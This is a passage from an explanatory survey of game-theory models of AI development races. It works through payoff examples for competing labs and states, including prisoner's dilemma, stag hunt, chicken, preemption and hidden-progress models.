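When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In an invented example, the prize is 100, each firm loses 50 in a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. With four firms, each expects 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 50 = 10, but with ten, each expects 8 − 10 = −2. A firm that drops out while the other nine continue still faces the full risk and expects −10, so it stays in. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that such firms "may as well participate". It is therefore consistent for an executive to warn of disaster, keep building and ask for a rule that binds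 everyone. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm might want such a rule out of self-interest, because it would no longer have to sacrifice safety to keep up.

When every firm has more to spend, AGI always arrives sooner. If there are fewer firms than the same critical number, the extra resources also make AGI safer, because each firm can invest in both speed and safety. Above that number, they make it more dangerous. Limiting access to chips could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms, even while slowing development.

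Competing countries have a further reason to hurry, because each wants to stop its rivals from winning. Armstrong and colleagues model this motive as enmity.

### Whether another competitor always adds risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier used a different model and reached nearly the opposite result, that two competitors are the worst case and further rivals make everyone more careful.

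Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows. If any player crosses an unknown threshold, all of them are ruined. A player who is more careful than the most reckless one gives up strength without making anyone safer, so they all end up equally reckless, at a level determined by the player who most wants to win.

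Call the value of surviving without the prize 0, a catastrophe −1 and winning v (Polborn writes π). Let α (alpha) measure how strongly the contest favours the strongest technology. If the risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, the probability of catastrophe with N players is

1 / (1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)).

With a v of 0.1 and an α of 30, this gives 42% for two players, 32% for five and 21% for ten. Going a little further always risks the player's own survival, and that loss is the same however many others share it. Each additional rival also makes going further less likely to win the contest.

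The result assumes that nobody values winning more than survival, which seems a mild assumption. It also describes only the safest outcome the players can sustain. Everyone dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium too, and ten players may find it harder than two to settle on the safer one.

Polborn's model and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* disagree largely because they make different assumptions about who can cause the disaster. In the latter, only the winner can, so an extra rival makes each firm's own carelessness matter less to it. In Polborn's model, any player can, so an extra rival does not have this effect.

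Gan examines something similar by changing one assumption. In the baseline, the industry is equally dangerous at a given research share however many labs it contains, so each new lab reduces the part of the danger that any one lab controls. Gan then fixes the danger per lab instead, at its level with three labs. The condition for waiting becomes

V ≥ 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

The prize's share of industry value, π, shrinks as more labs join, because each adds some value of its own. For each assumption, the table shows how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard for a racing lab to accept it, alongside the results of Polborn's formula.

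| Competitors | Gan, industry danger fixed | Gan, danger per lab fixed | Polborn, probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 42% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 39% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% | 35% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 32% |

If the danger per lab is fixed, each lab slows down when a fourth and a fifth competitor arrive. The industry still becomes more dangerous, at least in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, because more labs are running dangerous projects.

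In Polborn's model, ten equally reckless players are no more dangerous than one. This fits the paper's opening example, the fear among Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physics was the same for everyone, so a second bomb of the same power would have added no new risk of that kind. The model fits AI if all the labs use much the same methods and those methods would fail at the same point. Gan's version is the better guide if each lab can make its own mistakes, because every additional lab is then another chance for something to go wrong. Extra teams also usually added danger in the 2013 model, though not always.

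These results do not settle how many AI companies there should be. In Gan's baseline, going from three labs to two lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. But Gan and Polborn count only what the competitors themselves stand to win or lose, and leave out any harm from one company holding a technology that nobody else can match. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, observes that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk each distrust the others with sole control of such a technology. Someone who fears concentrated power could therefore accept Gan's figures and still want the third lab. Cowen wants the leading labs, including Meta and Google, to finish roughly level in a competitive market, but a level finish would not show that the race had been safe, since Gan's three labs also finish level and still face a 75% risk.

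## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

Two AI labs are in a prisoner's dilemma if each does better by skipping a month of testing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both tested. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. People who see the AI race this way tend to conclude that neither side can safely slow down. But fairly small changes to the payoffs turn the game into a stag hunt or a game of chicken, in which labs fail to hold back for different reasons and different remedies are needed.

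Suppose two sides each choose whether to race or wait. How a side ranks the four possible outcomes determines which game it is in.

| Game | A side's ranking, best to worst | Stable outcomes | What mutual restraint needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, both wait, both race, wait alone | Both race | Enforcement |
| Stag hunt | Both wait, race alone, both race, wait alone | Both wait, or both race | Assurance |
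| Chicken | Race alone, both wait, wait alone, both race | One races and the other waits | A way to stop either side committing itself first |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a side that is certain its rival will keep a promise still gains more by breaking its own. An agreement therefore needs a penalty large enough to remove that gain.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. No hunter wants to leave while the others stay, so each will stay if they have good reason to believe the others will.

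In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, unless the other has done the same. An AI company might try similar brinkmanship by signing data-centre contracts it cannot cancel. A promise to wait doesn't hold by itself, because each side would rather race once the other has agreed to yield.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for AI models, treats AI capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The same companies could be playing more than one of these games.

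### One set of stakes, three games

Let winning be worth 1 to a side, losing −1, a catastrophe −9 and mutual restraint 0. If one side builds advanced AI alone, it causes a catastrophe with probability q₁ and otherwise wins. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is q₂, and otherwise each side has an even chance of winning. A side's expected payoffs are then:

- Race alone: (1 − q₁) × 1 + q₁ × (−9) = 1 − 10q₁
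- Wait alone: (1 − q₁) × (−1) + q₁ × (−9) = −1 − 8q₁
- Both race: −9q₂, because the even chances of winning and losing cancel out
- Both wait: 0

| Risk if one builds (q₁) | Risk if both race (q₂) | Race alone | Both wait | Both race | Wait alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.4 | Chicken |
| 20% | 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |

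With risks of 5% and 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty of 0.6 for racing would lower the payoff from racing alone to −0.1 and from mutual racing to −1.5, so each side would do better to wait whether or not the rival races.

If only the risk from a two-sided race rises to 20%, the game becomes chicken, because racing against a rival that also races is now worse than losing to it. A side does better to race if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to yield. If neither side can signal who will yield, there is also an equilibrium in which each races 56% of the time, so both race 31% of the time.

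When a lone builder also runs a 20% risk, neither side wants to build alone, and the game is a stag hunt. A side now does better to wait if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to wait. Expecting the rival to wait is therefore a reason to wait in this game, but a reason to build in the other.

The equal-risk version of this model comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher. The post assumes that the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, could defeat or prevent any later one. Only the winner's system could then cause a catastrophe, so the risk is the same whether one side builds or both do. A side whose rival is racing therefore faces the same danger whether or not it races, but racing gives it a chance of winning. Chicken appears only when the post's model is extended to let the risk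 with one builder differ from the risk with two.

### Where the prisoner's dilemma ends

With equal risks, the game changes where building alone is worth exactly as much as mutual restraint. If q is the risk, W the value of winning and D the size of the loss in a catastrophe, that happens when

(1 − q)W − qD = 0, which gives q = W/(W + D).

Here W is 1 and D is 9, so the switch point is 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that point and a stag hunt above it. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the switch point falls to 1%.

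The cost of losing doesn't appear in the formula because a side deciding whether to break a mutual pause is comparing the pause with building alone, and its rival wins in neither case. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the related point, without algebra, that going fast is not clearly good even for someone selfish.

The post concludes that an agreement with China should be possible given the laboratory chiefs' own views of the risk, and notes that Amodei and Musk have put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more. It claims only that an agreement is possible in game theory. Two sides just past the switch point are in a stag hunt, but almost any suspicion will still make them race. With these stakes, a side should wait only if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is at least (1 − q)/(9q), where q is the risk of a takeover. That minimum is 90% at a risk of 11%, 63%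 at 15%, and 44% at 20%.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues reach a similar rule for companies. A company should cooperate, by keeping its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, if it expects more from doing so than from defecting, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. The companies can go on competing over everything else. Askell and colleagues derive five factors that make cooperation more attractive:

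1. High trust: each company thinks the other is likely to cooperate.
2. Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth more.
3. Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and its rival does not.
4. Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting a rival's cooperation.
5. Shared downside: mutual defection is worse for everyone.

How much each factor helps depends on the game. In a stag hunt, trust can be enough for companies to cooperate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, trust makes no difference, because a company that trusts its rival completely still does better to defect. Askell and colleagues note that chicken is an exception, since more trust makes a company *less* willing to cooperate. They also observe that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt, but not vice versa.

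Mutual racing is twice as dangerous in the second row of the payoff table as in the top row, so the shared downside, the fifth factor, is larger. This makes each side more willing to yield to a racing rival, but it also gives each side a reason to convince the other that it will never yield.

Askell and colleagues think one-round games make the problem look harder than it is. Companies that interact repeatedly can reward cooperation and retaliate against defection, which can make the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like those of a stag hunt.

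### Careful and accelerated development

Neither side builds anything in the "both wait" outcome of the payoff table. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider a milder kind of restraint in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They assume that two countries will keep going until one develops AGI, and that each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk.

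The country that reaches AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, which represents misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

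(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game, if c is larger.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. The head start is worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. If c is 10, a country gets 60 when both are careful and 70 when it accelerates alone, so mutual caution is not stable. If c is 30, accelerating alone yields 50, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases, because once its rival has accelerated, a country loses c whatever it does. The danger cancels out in the same way in the preemption model in which a shared catastrophe deters nobody.

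Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic in their model because it would require, for example, the careful country to be more likely to finish first than the accelerating one. But this depends on their assumption that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two, which they list among the assumptions that future work could change. If the cost were 10 with one country accelerating and 35 with both, the same prizes would produce chicken.

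### Repeated rounds

The report then models the countries investing over repeated rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, in which case the countries collect an interim return on their progress so far.

If each country fixes its pace in advance, mutual caution is stable only if the interim return from mutual caution exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than

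((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

If a head start is worth 20 and c is 10, careful development must earn about 1.1 more per round when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 10 more when the chance is 50%. Restraint is easier when AGI is further away and when careful products are more profitable.

Cooperation is easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", under which both countries are careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Their formula implies that if interim returns are the same at either pace, mutual caution is stable when

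c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With a 10% chance of AGI per round, c needs to exceed only 2 for an agreement to be stable, compared with 20 in the one-round game. A country that breaks the agreement gets a head start for one round and then faces a dangerous race until AGI arrives. With a 50% chance per round, c has to exceed 10, so an agreement that is stable while AGI is far off can break down as AGI gets closer.

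The trigger works only if each country notices the other's acceleration before much of the advantage is gone, so Abraham and colleagues stress ways to verify what a rival is doing. Root (2026), also writing for RAND, is less hopeful about repetition in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeated play makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike. Root finds that only adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

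Abraham and colleagues also assume in their 2025 report that both countries have the same information and agree about the size of the prize and the danger. They say the results would change if the countries' perceptions differed, if the country that came second had an advantage, or if accidents turned the public against a fast developer.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the assumptions of those who want the United States to race against those people's own conclusion. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. According to Katzke and Futerman, those assumptions make a race dangerous even for the leader:

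- A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it finishes.
- A system that could overpower the armed forces of a superpower could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control.
- The few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, which threatens the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

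Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint to racing and would race only if they expected their rivals to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and waiting alone 0. (Read in the usual way, their printed table swaps the values for racing alone and waiting alone, but the text around it makes the intended order clear.)

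With these payoffs, a state should wait if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will wait too. This supports their view that even far-from-perfect verification could make cooperation possible. In their other example, which is much less encouraging, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. Since it regards a Chinese victory as just as bad as a loss of control, it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% confident that China would not build.

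The gap between 11% and 90% comes mostly from how much worse a state considers catastrophe than defeat. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. A government that agreed with him would need much less assurance than one that considered defeat and catastrophe equally bad.

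Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspectors who could distinguish them would also learn secrets. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor because it would need enormous, visible data centres, though they concede that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this.

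### When a moratorium serves self-interest

The pause-or-race model of Roussel and colleagues also contains a stag hunt. C again stands for the cost of a catastrophe, with a safe victory worth 1. When technological uncertainty is low, their formulas give these results for evenly matched states competing for the whole prize:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if the other does, so the game is a stag hunt.
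- If C is above about 8.9, each state will pause even if the other races.

Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because skimping on safety then has less effect on who wins. Reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A moderate lead can ruin a truce that would have been stable between equals, while a long lead can make it better for the leader to pause even if the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Suppose C is 2, which would put two equal states in a stag hunt. If one state is far enough ahead to win 73% of the time when both go at the same pace, the laggard will race whatever the leader does, and the leader will respond by racing too. If the leader would win 88% of the time, the laggard still races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% if the leader pauses. But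 the leader does better to pause anyway, because it will probably win without taking the risk of racing.

The model assumes that if both states pause, they still compete to build superintelligence, but the winner is certain to build it safely. This assumption favors pausing, because if a pause only reduced the danger, C would have to be higher for pausing to be worthwhile.

Roussel and colleagues think states have limited room for a moratorium, but that this room is growing because governments and the public see the danger as more serious. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that year. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government puts the harm from a catastrophe above the threshold.

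### The case that racing stays dominant

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be extremely unstable if the race was close. He reasoned that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also know that a delay of a few months could leave them permanently behind. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes his claim that "breakout", a dash for superintelligence in defiance of a treaty, is "too easy".

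In the equal-risk model, fear of defeat can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff for losing does not affect the level of risk at which one game becomes the other. But it can make cooperation in the stag hunt much harder. At a 20% risk, a side needs to be 44% confident that its rival will wait before waiting is the better choice. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, with a payoff of −9 instead of −1, it would need to be 80% confident. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strong even if the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, and it is strongest where a state could hide a breakout until it was too late to respond.

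Another commentator, Hunter Ash, argues that AI lacks the deterrent that prevents nuclear war. Unlike with nuclear weapons, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so a state that has waited has nothing to retaliate with. This is a serious objection to any agreement that depends on punishing a breach after superintelligence exists. The grim trigger is less vulnerable because the punishment begins while both countries are still developing AI. Ash also says that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. In the post's model, that figure is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

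Some people value winning that highly. A commenter on the post points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might see victory as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. If W equals D, the switch point is 50%, and most risk estimates are below that. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely also face a prisoner's dilemma, even with the original stakes.

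At very low risks, the two sides may not want a pause. If the payoff is 1 for winning and −0.5 for losing, both would rather race than pause together when the risk is below about 2.7%. The post calls this a deadlock. The two sides then have no reason to agree to a pause, though people outside the race might still want them to stop.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed a 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, arguing that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but it doesn't show which game the United States and China are in, because waiting alone is the worst outcome in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. The games differ in whether a country would still want to race if its rival had verifiably stopped.

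### When the two sides see different games

The answer may differ between the two countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and that its abilities are hard to measure, so rivals are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. They may disagree about the danger for the same reasons.

Suppose an optimistic side puts the two risks at 5% and 10%, so it sees a prisoner's dilemma and races whatever its rival does. Its cautious rival puts both risks at 20% and sees a stag hunt. If the cautious side knows what the optimist believes, it expects a payoff of −2.6 from waiting and −1.8 from racing, so it races too, even though it thinks the race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe.

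If the cautious side instead puts the risks at 5% and 20%, it sees a game of chicken and yields. The optimist then builds alone and, unless there is a catastrophe, ends up in control of the technology. In Askell and colleagues' account of such disagreements among companies, a less cautious company sees less downside to defecting, and more cautious companies anticipate this and become less willing to cooperate.

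Both sides can race even if they agree about the risks. Suppose both put the risks at 20% and would happily wait together, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is an optimist who will race. Each can then be at most 40% confident that its rival will wait, which is less than the 44% it needs to wait itself, so both race.

Public statements may do little to correct such mistakes, because a company has a reason to appear worried about AI in a stag hunt, where that reassures its rivals, and unworried in chicken, where that may make them yield. Evidence that both sides can check is more useful, especially if it reaches the side that thinks the danger is small. In the first example, the optimist would honour a pause only if it raised its estimate of the risk of building alone from 5% to more than 10%, and the cautious side would have to know that it had done so.

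## Timing, preemption and hidden progress

A developer that can see its rival's progress can slow down, check whether the rival follows, and speed up again if it doesn't. Most of the models so far rule this out because each side chooses its speed or caution only once. When developers can watch each other and change course, mutual restraint is stable in one prominent model but has no chance of working in another.

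### What patent races showed

Economists studied these questions first in races for patents. In Loury's 1979 model, each firm decides once how much to invest, and competition stays vigorous until someone wins. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues let firms respond to each other's progress and found that competition can collapse. If the leader can make sure of staying ahead, a rival that is only slightly less likely to win still drops out. It keeps going only if it could leapfrog the leader and become the favourite.

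Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition changes the winner's behaviour only in the first stage of the race, if at all. This suggests that the pressure to hurry is greatest early in the race, while a small lead can still make rivals quit.

When progress depends partly on luck, the follower still has a reason to compete. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also found that both firms increase their research if the follower catches up. People seem to behave this way too, since average effort was highest when players were tied in a laboratory experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive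 Capacity*.

Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would in order to act before a rival. Fudenberg and Tirole showed in 1985 that when two firms each choose a date to adopt a new technology, each can keep moving its date earlier to beat the other, until adopting first is worth no more than adopting second.

None of these models contains a disaster. A firm that hurries may waste money, but it does not endanger its rivals.

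### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh add the risk of disaster in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk depends on how far above the threshold that firm is. Pausing above the threshold does not remove the risk immediately, because existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold catches up.

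A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, which here means advancing together exactly along the threshold, profits grow at only g times that rate, but there is no risk.

Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ and firms discount the future at a rate r. Measured in years of current profit, the two paths are worth

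pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

With a discount rate of 0.10, profit growth of 0.05 when both firms race, and a g of 0.5, pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.025) = 13.3. Racing is worth 1/(0.10 + 0.01 − 0.05) = 16.7 if the hazard, the yearly risk of disaster, is 0.01, but only 10 if it is 0.05. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.025, which is the profit growth the firms give up by going at half speed.

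That both firms prefer joint pacing does not yet make it an equilibrium. Each must also do better by keeping to it than by pulling ahead, and each must expect the other to keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable. A firm that races gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so it would abandon any joint pacing that was worth less.
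- If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
- If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and always racing is not.

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. If it slows down alone, it gives up its own growth while its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. If α is 0.12 and β is 0.07, the cutoffs are 2.5% and 6%.

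| Hazard per year | Value of pacing | Value of racing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.3 | 16.7 | Racing |
| 3% | 13.3 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 5% | 13.3 | 10.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 7% | 13.3 | 8.3 | Pacing |

At 5%, both firms would gain a third by pacing, yet two firms that expect each other to race will race. Neither can end the race by pacing first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races too, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then races. Slowing is worse because the leader gives up its lead for only a short period of safety.

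A visible threat of future racing can keep the firms pacing, which is the better outcome. Suppose they adopt the grim trigger from RAND's repeated game, in which they pace until one breaks away, then race forever. Each sees the other's speed at once, so a firm that breaks away gains no head start and gets only the racing payoff. In the middle region, the threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races, so the trigger is enough to keep pacing stable.

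The firms also have to start pacing in time. If they are already above the threshold, they must wait through a period of risk without growth until safety catches up. With a hazard of 5% and the same numbers as before, both firms do better by waiting than by racing only if safety will catch up within about 4.6 years. Two firms that would have chosen to pace from the beginning may therefore both prefer to race once they are too far above the threshold.

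Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first cutoff from 2.5% to 1%. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs responded to more productive safety research by speeding up. Part of the difference is that safety in Fudenberg and Koh's model advances by itself, at no cost to the firms. Their firms also know exactly where the threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about whether their systems have already passed it.

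### A catastrophe that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, is the model in which the size of the catastrophe deters nobody. Two players are close to AGI and each decides whether to deploy it. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

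leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I.

Suppose the prize is 100, the chance of safety is 80%, deployment costs 10, the follower wins nothing and each player loses 500 in a catastrophe. The leader expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −100. Leading is better by 70, so a player will deploy a system that it expects to make it worse off. If each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, the expected payoffs are −130 and −200, and the advantage of leading is still 70.

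Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 12.5, above which leading is better than following, to 137.5, above which deployment is worthwhile in itself. Doubling the harm from the catastrophe raises the upper end to 262.5 and leaves the lower end unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

A player that thinks its system is safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry. If it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 70%, following is worth −150 instead of −100. Tan calls the extra 50 the saviour premium, which is the difference between the two probabilities multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe. The developers who most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rivals therefore have the strongest motive to deploy first.

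"Warning shots", disasters serious enough to frighten everyone but not to end the race, would therefore not slow it down. They would raise each player's estimate of D, which cancels out, and might push players who trust only themselves to race harder. Tan makes an exception for a disaster that leads governments to change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability. But even in Tan's formula, a warning shot might also lower the players' estimate of π, which does not cancel out. If they came to think that a system had a 40% chance of being safe instead of 80%, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from 12.5 to 25, so they would still race for a prize of 100.

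### Why the two models disagree

Tan's follower is a player whose rival has already deployed. Tan assigns no payoff to both players waiting, and defends this by distinguishing a race that has not begun, in which the players can still choose restraint, from one already underway, in which each assumes the other is accelerating.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much this matters. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike first survives as long as its rival also holds back, so the cost of war counts only against striking. With the numbers above, the prize needed to justify a first strike would be 137.5 instead of 12.5, and it would rise with the cost of war.

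AI could lie anywhere between these cases. Suppose a player thinks that if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability p, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. Waiting is then worth −100p and deploying is worth −30, so the player deploys if p is above 30%. If the catastrophe costs 1,000, it deploys only if p is above 65%, and if the catastrophe costs 5,000, only if p is above 93%. The danger drops out of the comparison completely only when the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival might not deploy, a greater danger does discourage the player from deploying, though it may not be enough to stop it.

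Much therefore depends on whether one side's pause lowers the total risk. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it can, because a leader that slows down holds back the frontier and gives its rival a reason to slow down too once the rival catches up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a harsher case in which a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival, now developing alone, will have no reason to continue, and both firms stop sooner when the danger is greater.

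The same paper then considers a danger that persists after everyone has stopped. In this case, a uniformly higher level of risk *prolongs* the race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less future to protect. The paper calls this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It works differently from Tan's cancellation, but in both cases holding back gives a player too little protection for the danger to restrain that player.

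It also matters whether a firm can reverse its decision. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that pauses can start racing again, which lets it threaten to do so. In Tan's game, deployment ends the game, so there is no later round in which to punish it. Fudenberg and Koh expect that letting firms restart in *Racing to Ruin* could help them stop earlier, but could also keep them racing past the point where they would otherwise have stopped.

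In Tan's model, a more valuable second place weakens the pressure, but the catastrophe still cancels out. If the follower gets a quarter of the prize instead of nothing, the advantage of leading falls from 70 to 30. At one half, there is no advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms that are behind keep earning and can catch up.

Their model better describes companies that release one system after another and can each survive a period in second place. Tan's model fits a final, irreversible step taken by players who expect to lose everything if they come second. The race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster, which Tan cites as consistent with the model. It is consistent, but we would expect the same acceleration if the governments did not believe the warnings.

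### Progress that rivals cannot see

The threat of future racing works only if a firm notices that its rival has raced ahead. Developers have internal models that the public has not seen, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. The rival observes the capability only when the firm deploys it. A firm can then race in secret during the lag and build a lead that its rival can never close if both race afterwards.

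With the numbers in the table, pacing survives a lag of up to about two years if the hazard is 3%, and about 15 years if it is 5%. At 2.6%, where the firms only just prefer pacing, it breaks down once the lag exceeds five months. Stronger rivalry shortens these limits. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.25, joint growth is unchanged, but the limit at a hazard of 3% falls from about two years to about six months. Secrecy is therefore most damaging where restraint is barely worthwhile or where relative position matters a lot. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal research.

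Firms may also fail to notice that a rival has stopped. In an example in *Racing to Ruin*, disaster comes after an average of one year if two firms keep racing. If both are known to be rational, slow news alone can keep them racing forever only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Doubt about whether a rival is rational does far more harm, because every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks the other is very likely to be a fanatic that will never stop.

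Faster news does not always help when trust is low. Suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. With the example's other numbers, two rational firms can still agree to stop at once if news takes three years to arrive. If it takes one year, they can't, because each is tempted to keep racing until it has seen the other stop. If it takes six months, stopping becomes possible again, since a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

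Secrecy can also make a country race to catch a rival that is actually behind it. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the "missile gap". In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961, when the United States discovered its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965.

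In the formal model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, players choose their level of safety only once, so they can use public information to judge how close the race is but not to punish cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms use public information mainly to enforce restraint. An inspection regime would serve both purposes, and the two effects could work against each other. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while the rival is visibly far from the goal, but to intensify it when a laggard learns that the leader is about to finish.

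### Laggards who gamble

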